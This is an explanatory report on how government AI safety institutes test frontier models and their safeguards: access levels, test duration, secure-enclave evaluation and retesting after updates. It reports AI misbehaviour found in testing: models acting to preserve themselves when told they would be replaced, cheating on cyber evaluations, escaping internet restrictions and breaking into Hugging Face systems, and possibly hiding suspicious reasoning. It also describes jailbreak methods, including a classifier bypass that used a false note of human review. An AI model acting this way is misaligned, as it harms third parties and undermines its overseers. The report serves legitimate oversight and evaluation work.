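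An independent comparison by FAR.AI in July 2026 also favored OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for much less. The institutes can't be credited with the whole difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic also spent heavily on their own testing, and Google also had an agreement with UK AISI, expanded in December 2025. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that still got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

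UK AISI has extended its testing to other companies and other kinds of safeguard. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. In July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies run internally. These tests check whether a monitor would detect a model misbehaving on its own, rather than a malicious user as in the 2025 work.

UK AISI's testing of Anthropic's models has been less consistent. Its publications show that it tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but those tests covered the models' behavior and abilities, not their misuse safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed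 a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models and testing their safeguards. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

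## Does ongoing access find more than a single test?

Ongoing access probably finds more than a single test, but the 2025 collaborations do not show how much of the gain came from having access for longer. Their testers also had much deeper access than the testers of 2024, which could by itself explain many of the findings.

OpenAI and Anthropic credited both the duration and the depth of access. OpenAI wrote that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Anthropic said that single evaluations have value, but that outsiders who stay longer come to know a system well and find more complex weaknesses in it. It listed deep access as a separate lesson. UK AISI credited the in-depth access but made no such claim about duration.

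### What a week leaves out

UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, and Anthropic released the model on September 29. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behavior, also received a snapshot. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that both testers had less than a week. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) that the testers sent their first findings "on fairly short notice".

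UK AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios where it discovered, or was told, that it would be replaced. It acted to preserve its current state about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Claude Opus 4.1. But it also remarked without prompting in 16.6 percent of cases that it seemed to be in a test, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the lower rate of self-preservation is weaker evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves outside tests. Apollo saw little deception, but it also could not rule out that the model was behaving well partly because it knew it was in a test.

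Solving this problem takes longer than noticing it, because testers have to build more realistic scenarios, check that the model no longer recognizes them as tests, and run everything again. UK AISI called its findings preliminary and said it was still working to make its tests more realistic. It returned to the model after release, and in November 2025 it published lessons from alignment evaluations that included Sonnet 4.5.

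Anthropic's own researchers got part of the answer before release by suppressing internal signals that Sonnet 4.5 produces when a situation looks artificial. This could increase misaligned behavior, but even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The experiment required access to the model's internals, so an outside team that could only send prompts could not have run it, however long its access lasted.

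Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. These testers have time to use standard prompts, public benchmarks and their existing tools, but usually not to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, about four times what the Sonnet 4.5 testers had. The argument is plausible, but it rests on published evaluation reports and earlier research rather than on an experiment that gave comparable teams different amounts of time and counted what they found.

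Some failures are so rare that 20 days would not be enough either. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security backdoor about once in every million coding requests. If testers sent 100,000 coding requests, their chance of seeing at least one backdoor would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. To catch a failure that rare, someone would probably have to monitor the model in public use, where it handles far more requests.

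### Changes after the test

A developer may change its safeguards in response to a test, and the tester may never see the result. This happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final version, as Digital Watch also reported.

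OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card called these safeguards the company's strongest to date. That may well be right, but UK AISI, which had broken an earlier version, could not confirm it. With standing access, the institute could have tried the jailbreak again once OpenAI had corrected the configuration. Neither news account mentions a later retest.

Measured capability can also rise while the model stays the same, because people learn how to get more out of it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how UK AISI's cyber testing staff spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around one leading model by rewriting its instructions, giving it better tools and changing how it handled long tasks. The model's score on a development set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best new scaffold also reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the text-processing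 budget that an unoptimized one needed. A team with one week could not have done this work and would have reported too low a score.

Outsiders make similar improvements after a model is released. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the best external scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The advantage was smaller in UK AISI's most recent testing, although the institute was unsure why.

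Testers also discover problems with their own methods. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. After such discoveries, an institute may want to rerun old tests on old models. It can run some of them on the public versions, but it needs the helpful-only version again for tasks that safeguards block. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also recommend that outsiders keep access to the same version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the original tests.

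### Risks that come before the test

Companies use their models before they release them. Late in training, Anthropic's staff widely used snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary engineering work, and an automated monitor checked about 10 percent of the model's actions. Anthropic saw no increase in worrying behavior compared with earlier models. But if there had been a serious problem with internal use, a test that began a week before the public release would have come too late to prevent it.

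In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) uses the incident to argue that risk depends on how developers use and control their models internally. It also notes that models meant only for internal use may never be tested by outsiders, because a planned public release usually triggers such tests. Standing access would help with this only if it covered internal models.

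Another difficulty is that models may become more aware during training that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that measured how often OpenAI's o3 expressed this awareness. The rate rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent over a stage of training that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to improve o3's capabilities.

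People who favor testing during training worry that a bad tendency could grow and then disappear from view. Apollo Research has warned that a model might learn to stop writing down suspicious reasoning, or to phrase it innocently, while still acting on it. Testers would then see no trace of it in the final model. The o3 result supports only the first part of this concern. Evaluation awareness rose, but the figures do not show that it later disappeared, so a test at the end of that stage could still have detected it. Such a test would not have revealed when the change happened or which part of the training caused it.

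Anthropic observed a similar rise during the training of Sonnet 4.5. When UK AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test, the model was no better at telling than its predecessors. Anthropic concluded that the ability was probably present near the start of this phase of training, and that the model had become more inclined to act on it or mention it. Its researchers reached this conclusion by comparing several snapshots of the model, which an institute with only the last snapshot could not have done, even with a year to study it.

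### Time and depth increased together

In 2025 the testers had months instead of one limited period, inside access to the safeguards, and regular contact with the engineers. Any of these differences could have produced more findings. OpenAI said that the non-public tools and information made UK AISI's work more efficient and exposed some failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach.

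A short test might have produced some of the findings. For example, government testers got past Anthropic's early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. A tester who could see the classifier's score change might find this trick within days. The automated system that turned weak jailbreaks into strong ones is more likely to have needed ongoing access, since the testers had to build it first. But a team could also build such a system between tests and use it in the next one.

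The published counts do not show whether ongoing access finds more than a single test. UK AISI's vulnerability reports to OpenAI averaged roughly one a week, but OpenAI did not say when each report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pace rose as the testers learned the system. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of wider testing of its biological safeguards over three campaigns, but did not say how many hours UK AISI worked. Nobody gave another team the same access for just a week or two, so there are no results from a short test to compare with UK AISI's.

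Complex flaws tend to turn up late in any long search, which explains Anthropic's remark about complex vulnerabilities more simply than growing expertise does. Suppose testers learn nothing as they go, and each week they have a 50 percent chance of finding one flaw and a 5 percent chance of finding a more complex one. Within 12 weeks, they will almost certainly find the first. Their chance of finding the second is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, compared with 5 percent in a one-week test.

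That is still a reason to search for longer, but it does not show that people get better at attacking a system the longer they work with it. If only the total hours matter, and testers can divide up the search, 12 people could do the same work in one week.

A few short efforts suggest that skilled testers with deep access can find vulnerabilities within weeks. CAISI seems to have found its attack on ChatGPT Agent within about two weeks of the product's release. In 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring with employee-like access and found several unknown vulnerabilities. METR considered one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. FAR.AI attacked GPT-5 for a week and found no clean bypass like UK AISI's. But UK AISI had more time and more inside information, so it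 is unclear which one mattered.

The fixes are harder to assess than the findings because the companies reported their own repairs. The closest thing to independent confirmation is UK AISI's favorable view of OpenAI's safeguards, as reported by OpenAI, but UK AISI had attacked successive versions. A one-off test usually ends before the developer finishes the repair, so the ability to check fixes is one benefit that does come from continued access.

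### How long it takes to break safeguards

In 2025, UK AISI reported a 40-fold increase in the expert time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak. The figure comes from only two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Once developed, the two attacks worked about equally well.

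Xander Davies of UK AISI said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that, on a single model, requests related to biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. He attributed the difference to the companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of topics.

| System | Requests | Expert time to a jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
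| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours | UK AISI |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| The same unnamed model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Malicious cyber requests | 6 hours | The Decoder |

These figures come from different systems, topics and possibly levels of access, so they do not form a trend. They do show that an expert could find one universal jailbreak in a well-defended system within a working week, and usually within a day. A pre-release test allows enough time for that, but perhaps not enough to find another jailbreak after the developer has fixed the first.

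More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The effort a company put into its defenses seemed to matter much more. Evaluators therefore have to test safeguards directly rather than infer their strength from a model's capability.

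A short test is least informative when it finds nothing. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every *m* hours of work. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/*m*), which is below 5 percent only if *m* is less than about a third of *T*. If five people each work 40 hours, for a total of 200, and find no jailbreaks, they can be fairly confident that finding one takes more than about 67 hours of work on average, but not that it takes more than 100.

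Longer testing matters for the best defenses. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's second-generation classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation, this suggests that finding one would take at least 570 hours on average, though only for people with similar skills and access. A one-week test of the same system would probably also have found none, but it would have provided far less evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

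### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fairly simple study could show whether testers get better at finding flaws as they spend more time with a system. A company would freeze one version of a model and its safeguards and give one team the same access to it for six months. The team would stay the same size and record the date and severity of each finding and the hours spent on it. If the testers benefit from getting to know the system, serious findings per week should hold steady or rise, even as the easy ones run out. If serious findings drop sharply after the first two weeks, a short test would have caught most of them.

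The frozen version is important because OpenAI changed its safeguards between UK AISI's attacks, and each change could remove some flaws and introduce others. A drop in findings might then mean either that the testers had run out of ideas or that the defenses had improved. The company could still apply fixes to the live product while the team continued to attack the frozen copy.

At the end of the six months, the company could give a new version to three teams for two weeks:

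- the original team, with deep access;
- a new team of similar size and skill, with the same deep access and documents;
- another new team, with only what an ordinary customer gets.

The gap between the first two teams would measure the value of experience with the system, and the gap between the two new teams would measure the value of depth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues already treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate variables, but they assume constant staffing, so more time always means more expert hours. The three-team comparison would instead hold hours constant.

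One such trial would not be enough, because the number of flaws found would be small. If two equally good teams found 12 flaws between them, a split of 8 to 4 or wider would occur by chance 39 percent of the time. The company could reduce this problem by planting a few dozen known flaws and counting how many each team found. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the company would also have to repeat the exercise on several releases.

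A rough answer may be available sooner. The companies and the institutes presumably have records of when each 2025 report arrived and how much work went into it. They could publish the dates, hours and severity ratings without describing the attacks.

### The case for single tests

The best argument for a one-off pre-release test is that it can produce findings while the developer can still delay the release, add safeguards or withhold a feature. Developers of hosted models can also respond to later findings, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but developers of open-weight models mostly cannot. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer can no longer patch a jailbreak or stop a dangerous capability from spreading, and users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

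How much pre-release findings actually influence decisions is less clear, since OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished patching a jailbreak from UK AISI.

Results from single tests are also easier to compare across models. If an institute runs the same tasks, with the same scaffold and computing budget, on each model just before release, it can see whether one model is more capable than the last. UK AISI's findings on Sonnet 4.5 depend on this kind of comparison. The institute warned that the absolute rates would not carry over to normal use, and that only the differences between models were informative. When testers improve their attacks every week while engineers improve the defenses, the product may become safer, but the weekly results are harder to compare because the test conditions keep changing.

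Ongoing access and single tests are best compared within one institute, because two institutes can reach different results on the same model if they test it differently. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standard methods between UK AISI and CAISI.

The third argument is about the time and work that testing takes. UK AISI said in 2024 that its evaluation suites had taken thousands of hours to build, but that it could then run several exercises quickly and at the same time. Each further test takes little work by comparison. A long engagement ties up staff on both sides, and OpenAI had to do custom engineering to give UK AISI its deeper access. A long test also delays the release if the developer waits for the testers to finish. If the developer keeps training the model during the test, the released version may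 differ too much from the one the testers studied.

In the areas the testers examined, Anthropic found no significant differences between the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots it had shared and the released model. The short test therefore applied to the released model, although it had little depth.

### Substitutes or complements?

Ongoing testing and one-off pre-release tests compete for the hours of an institute with a fixed staff. But neither company replaced one-off tests with ongoing access in 2025, since both collaborations included tests before specific releases.

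A fixed testing period works fairly well for capability tests, because the model's weights do not change once the developer has finished training, and an institute can often repeat the test later on the public version. Safeguards change more often, so a safeguard test result can be out of date within days. Standing access is therefore likely to add most in safeguard testing, especially when it lets the institute retry old attacks on the current system.

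Long collaborations can also improve later short tests. For example, UK AISI's attacks on o3's safeguards also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. Better scaffolding can be reused too. UK AISI spent two weeks working on its cyber agent, which is too long for a test like Sonnet 4.5's, but it can apply what it learned in later cyber tests.

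## What would an institute with rolling access be able to use?

An institute with rolling access should be able to test each new version of a model, with and without safeguards, and should have enough information to know what it is testing. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied much of this access and information in 2025, but arranged it for particular pieces of work. Two documents outline a more permanent arrangement: a taxonomy of evaluator access from January 2026, and a list of requirements that UK AISI published in October 2024, after its first year of testing.

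### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues wrote the taxonomy for outside evaluators in general. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, because a developer can provide plenty of one but little of another.

With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. This can include access to checkpoints from training, a helpful-only version, the model's chain of thought, and the option to turn the classifiers off. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's workings. The tester might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the tester chooses). White-box access lets the tester read and change the model's internal signals directly.

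Each level of access makes different tests possible. A tester who sees a model's output probabilities can estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer without drawing hundreds of samples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. The probabilities can also help someone work out a model's size and design, so deeper access carries more commercial risk.

The information covers training data, how the developer has set up the product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For test results, a developer can at a minimum offer a bare assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A developer could go further and describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

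Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and suggest which releases each might suit.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and switchable classifiers | Basic facts about training and setup, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
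| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over sampling, and classifier responses | AL1 plus deployment settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internal signals and classifiers | AL2 plus detailed data breakdowns, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test result |

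They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, though they acknowledge the code is open to interpretation. They think companies could offer AL2 today. AL3 is more experimental, since they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The levels describe single evaluations and fit a stream of updates less well. If a developer updates its model every month, an institute that takes the full twenty business days (four weeks) to test each update will barely finish before the next version arrives. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as offering "minimal time", which seems inconsistent with a four-week minimum.

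Choosing a level also requires some idea of how capable the new model is, which the test should establish. A developer may honestly but wrongly call an update minor. Rolling access at AL1, with a right to move up to AL2, would let the institute take a first measurement before anyone decided which level was needed. Deeper access could also make up for some lost time, because a tester who sees the probabilities needs fewer samples.

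### What the interface has to supply

The institute first needs to be told that a new version exists. Otherwise it may find out when the public does, too late to test before release. Notice requires a rule about which changes count, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* offers a starting point. Its examples include large model updates, new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a specialist field, and the ability to take in more text at once. A rule based on that list would cover many changes that the phrase "major new models" in the 2024 US agreements might leave out.

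UK AISI also wanted to test again when outsiders discovered a new jailbreak or built better agent software. Developers can't give advance notice of these events, so the institute has to watch for them itself and have working access when they happen.

Every version also needs a stable identifier. A product can keep its public name while the developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its classifiers. If the same test then gives a different result, staff cannot tell whether the model changed, the safeguards changed, or the difference is due to chance. Since companies often update safeguards separately from the model, the interface should identify both the model version and the safeguard version.

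Old versions should remain available after new ones replace them. If an institute improves its agent software and then sees a higher score on a new model, it can run the improved software on the old model to find out how much of the gain came from the software. It can't do this if the developer has withdrawn the old model. Keeping every version running would be expensive, but the developer could store old versions and load them when the institute asks.

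UK AISI wanted both the helpful-only version of a model and the version planned for public release, as well as control over individual safeguards. An institute that tests only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, but it needs that version to measure the protection safeguards provide. UK AISI also asked for fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues put in AL2, so its 2024 requirements already went beyond their lowest level.

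Query limits can make all this access useless. CAISI's cyber test of o1 allowed ten attempts at each of 40 challenges and up to 100 messages per attempt, for a maximum of 40,000 messages. With a limit of 1,000 messages a day, the test could take 40 days. Staff under pressure would probably cut the number of attempts, and might miss abilities that appear only occasionally.

Logs are harder to design because developers want an audit trail of who connected and what they did, so that they can trace a leak or notice a stolen account. But UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its test questions. One solution is for the developer to record the account, time, model version and amount of use, while the institute keeps the questions and answers. The institute's staff need that record to reconstruct an odd result or show the developer's engineers how an attack worked.

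Finally, the institute needs a direct channel to people who can fix what it finds. OpenAI repaired the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. If a report waits in a general inbox, users remain exposed. The developer should also use the channel to share information with the institute, since UK AISI asked for regular technical discussions and the developer's own results.

Some findings will be hard to share through any channel. In 2024, UK AISI was still working out how to report results related to national security to developers. It also wanted to share enough for a developer to trust a result and fix the problem, without revealing its full testing method. An institute and a developer would have to agree in advance who at the company may receive such details.

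### One model, from training to update

Suppose a developer starts training a new model in January, and in April a checkpoint beats the developer's previous best model on general tests. Under rolling access, the institute receives a notice, a version identifier and black-box access to the checkpoint. The checkpoint has no refusal training to interfere with testing, but it may follow instructions poorly because it is unfinished. A high score in a dangerous area is therefore a useful warning, but the institute can take only weak reassurance from a low one.

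In June the developer supplies a near-final snapshot in helpful-only and safeguarded forms, with prototype classifiers and a description of the safeguards. The institute does most of its capability testing at this stage. UK AISI has considered testing earlier "proxy" models in this way because it leaves more time than waiting for the final version. It was unsure how to define how similar a proxy must be to the released model, or how to check that similarity.

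The institute can save more time by preparing before the snapshot arrives. UK AISI writes and reviews its experiments and drafts of its reports before setting up the model for testing. Staff can then spend the test period running the experiments and adapting them to the model.

The institute receives the release version in July. Staff see from its identifier that the model has changed since June, so they repeat some of the earlier tests and attack the complete set of safeguards. They send a working jailbreak to the developer, which patches its classifiers. The model identifier stays the same, but the safeguard identifier changes, and the institute tries the jailbreak again.

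After the public release in August, the institute keeps access to both the public and helpful-only versions. In September somebody publishes a new attack, and the institute tries it without having to request access. In November the developer adds web search and lets the model read much longer documents. The institute receives the updated version before users do, with a list of changes, and compares it with the August release, which is still available.

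With access only to the July version, the institute would have missed the April warning and had less time for its main tests. In September it could have attacked only the public product, with no helpful-only version for comparison.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Lasting access exposes the developer's unreleased products and known weaknesses to more people, for longer. Charnock and colleagues recommend controls that other industries already use. Each tester would get only the access their role requires, through an account that expires automatically. Testers would work through an interface, so the model's files would stay on the developer's servers. Confidentiality agreements would cover what they learn, and the developer could restrict the most sensitive documents to a supervised reading room.

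To protect commercial secrets, UK AISI divides staff into groups with named members and gives each group access only to what it needs. It also assigns a code name to each main AI company and a separate one to each pre-release test. These barriers matter more for an institute with access to several companies at once, because a tester could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to a competitor.

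Rolling access conflicts with the common security rule of ending access when the work ends. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the defence think tank RUSI, includes lingering access and stolen credentials among seven categories of risk and recommends time limits on access. The report had support from Google and does not cover access by government regulators, but the same weaknesses would apply to an institute's accounts. A workable compromise would be to make the institute's right of access permanent but have each person's account expire, for example every 90 days, unless both sides renewed it.

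The institute also has to keep its test questions secret, because if they enter a model's training data, later scores may reflect memory instead of ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to log the questions, but the institute then has to trust both the developer's good faith and its systems. The institute could avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over the files of their best models.

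### Testing inside a secure enclave

One way to test a secret model with secret questions is to use a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer chip. The chip uses secret keys built in by its manufacturer to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that runs the computer cannot read it.

The chip also calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. In this process, called attestation, each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to run. If both checks pass, the developer uploads its model and the institute uploads its questions over encrypted connections. The software runs the test and releases only the agreed results. The enclave then shuts down and erases its memory.

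The fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which software produced it. Ideally, they can inspect the source code and build the program themselves to see whether they get the same fingerprint. Even then, they have to trust the hardware. As Trask and colleagues explain, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer could defeat the protection if they colluded.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of work, tried the method with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a small pilot that used public stand-ins for the real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download. UK AISI hosted five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers.

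Each organization kept its material on its own server and offered the other a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code. Staff on both sides then reviewed and approved it, and a shared log recorded their actions. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud received the model and questions, ran the approved code, and returned the results only to the researcher.

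Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96 percent agreeing on what to run. This suggests that human approval could be a bigger obstacle than the enclave itself, though a test with five questions and a tiny model cannot show how long a full evaluation would take.

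The trial also left some secrets unprotected. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally hide. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code, though not its questions. They thought the basic research problems were solved, but that the largest models would still require significant engineering. One engineering problem is that a large model runs on many chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about its design. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not achieved the main goal of protecting two organizations' real secrets.

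On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes two evaluations of a model from the company's Gemini Flash Lite line. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing organization, used unreleased questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

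This trial was much more realistic but depended heavily on Google. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also judged it too difficult to replace all its proprietary code with open-source code, so nobody outside could inspect everything in the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The usual argument for an enclave, that the cloud provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to see inside, is weaker when the provider also owns the model and helps to verify the software.

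The model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Trask and colleagues hope to extend the method to clusters of chips, which the largest models require. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

Under rolling access, enclaves would suit a fixed set of secret questions better than red-teaming. Once both sides had approved the code, the institute could run the same questions on every new version. Red-teaming is harder because a tester changes the attack after each failure and cannot wait for the developer to approve every new program. The developer could approve a general tool for sending prompts, but its engineers would then see and learn from the attacks only if the testers reported them separately.

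In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations that keep models, data or test questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement names no AI developer that would supply a model.

### Proposals for lasting access

UK AISI came close to proposing rolling access in 2024. It described tests at intervals throughout a model's life as a "more sophisticated approach" than testing before and after release. It also asked to fine-tune models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. But it offered these ideas as a starting point for discussion and did not ask for automatic access to every version.

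The EU's code of practice goes further on access after release. As Charnock and colleagues read it, companies that sign the code must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and their chains of thought, so that the evaluators can monitor risks. Both would be important parts of a rolling interface. Charnock and colleagues also favor deeper API access, standard terms that reduce negotiation, and a coordinator on the developer's staff.

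The developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), is more cautious. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a supplement to companies' internal teams. That position allows lasting access but does not commit a developer to provide it.

In OpenMined's early projects, the model's owner could reject any question a researcher proposed, however well the technology protected the owner's secrets. Beers and Toner suggest legislation that would require companies to cooperate with important research. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill from 2021 that would have made social media companies give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. Lawmakers writing a similar law for AI would have to specify which model versions it covered and whether it included models without safeguards.

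## How can an institute reassess only what an update changed?

In difference-focused reassessment, an institute tests an updated model mainly on what changed since the baseline model, the last version that received a full assessment. It reuses its earlier results for the parts that stayed the same, which helps it keep up with frequent updates. But the institute needs to know what the update changed, and both the developer's description and a small number of test runs can be misleading.

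*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains why partial retesting can be sound. A conclusion about an AI system depends on several linked claims, for example that the tasks represent the real danger, that the scoring is correct, and that the tested version is the one people use. An update reopens only the claims whose "object, conditions, or assumptions it changes". Task definitions and scoring rules can often carry over, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially. Even if new versions come too quickly for anyone to gather that evidence, results for the old model do not automatically apply to the new one.

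### From the change notice to the decision

Several papers from 2026 describe parts of a suitable procedure, mainly for organizations that run language models in their own products. A government institute could adapt these parts as follows.

The developer first sends a change notice that identifies the old and new versions. The notice covers changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its tools, its safeguards, its context (the instructions, memory and documents it works with) and its deployment (who can use it and how). If the developer has trained the model further, it cannot list every ability that the training affected, so it should describe the training and supply its own before-and-after results. It should also state which of the five areas have not changed, because a false statement is easier to identify later than an omission.

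Staff then sort the changes by type, because each type leaves different evidence intact.

| What changed | What usually carries over | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Task definitions and scoring rules | Capability in every dangerous area, refusals, and the complete set of safeguards |
| Tools or scaffolding | Results from tests without tools | Agent tasks that use the new tool, and hijacking through it |
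| Safeguards | Capability results from the helpful-only model | Old jailbreaks, and new attacks on the changed layer |
| Context | Results from short tests with the same instructions | Long conversations, stored memory, and instructions hidden in documents |
| Deployment | Capability results, if users get the same model and tools | Whether the safeguards suit the new users and features |

Updates often combine several types of change. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, recommends changing one variable at a time. When a company replaces a model and rewrites its prompts, testers should first try the new model with the old prompts, then introduce the new prompts. This identifies the cause of a problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three changes, each switched on or off, produce eight possible versions, and the developer would have to supply them all.

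An institute should therefore start with the version users will get. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise recommends evaluating an update in the configuration the developer will deploy, including its memory, tool policies and workflows. If the results have changed and staff need to know why, they can ask for the separate versions.

### Repeat tests and targeted tests

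Every update then goes through the same fixed set of repeat tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact set drawn from a system's main uses and from failures testers have already seen. The tests run automatically whenever the model version, the prompts or a major part of the document collection changes. Testers judge the answers by the same criteria as before, looking for breaches such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal rather than for changes in wording.

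A government institute's set could include a sample of cyber and biology tasks, hijacking scenarios, and every jailbreak its staff have found in earlier versions. The institute should run the set for every new version identifier, even if the notice reports no relevant change. Otherwise it would depend entirely on the notice to decide whether to test.

*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for comparing two versions on such a set:

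D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here *x* is a request, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the types of outcome that the old and new versions produce, such as an answer or a refusal. D is the share of requests for which the type changes. Suppose that, in a set of 200 requests, the updated model answers 10 that it used to refuse and refuses 10 that it used to answer. Its overall refusal rate is the same, but D is 10 percent, and staff can inspect the 20 requests whose outcome type changed.

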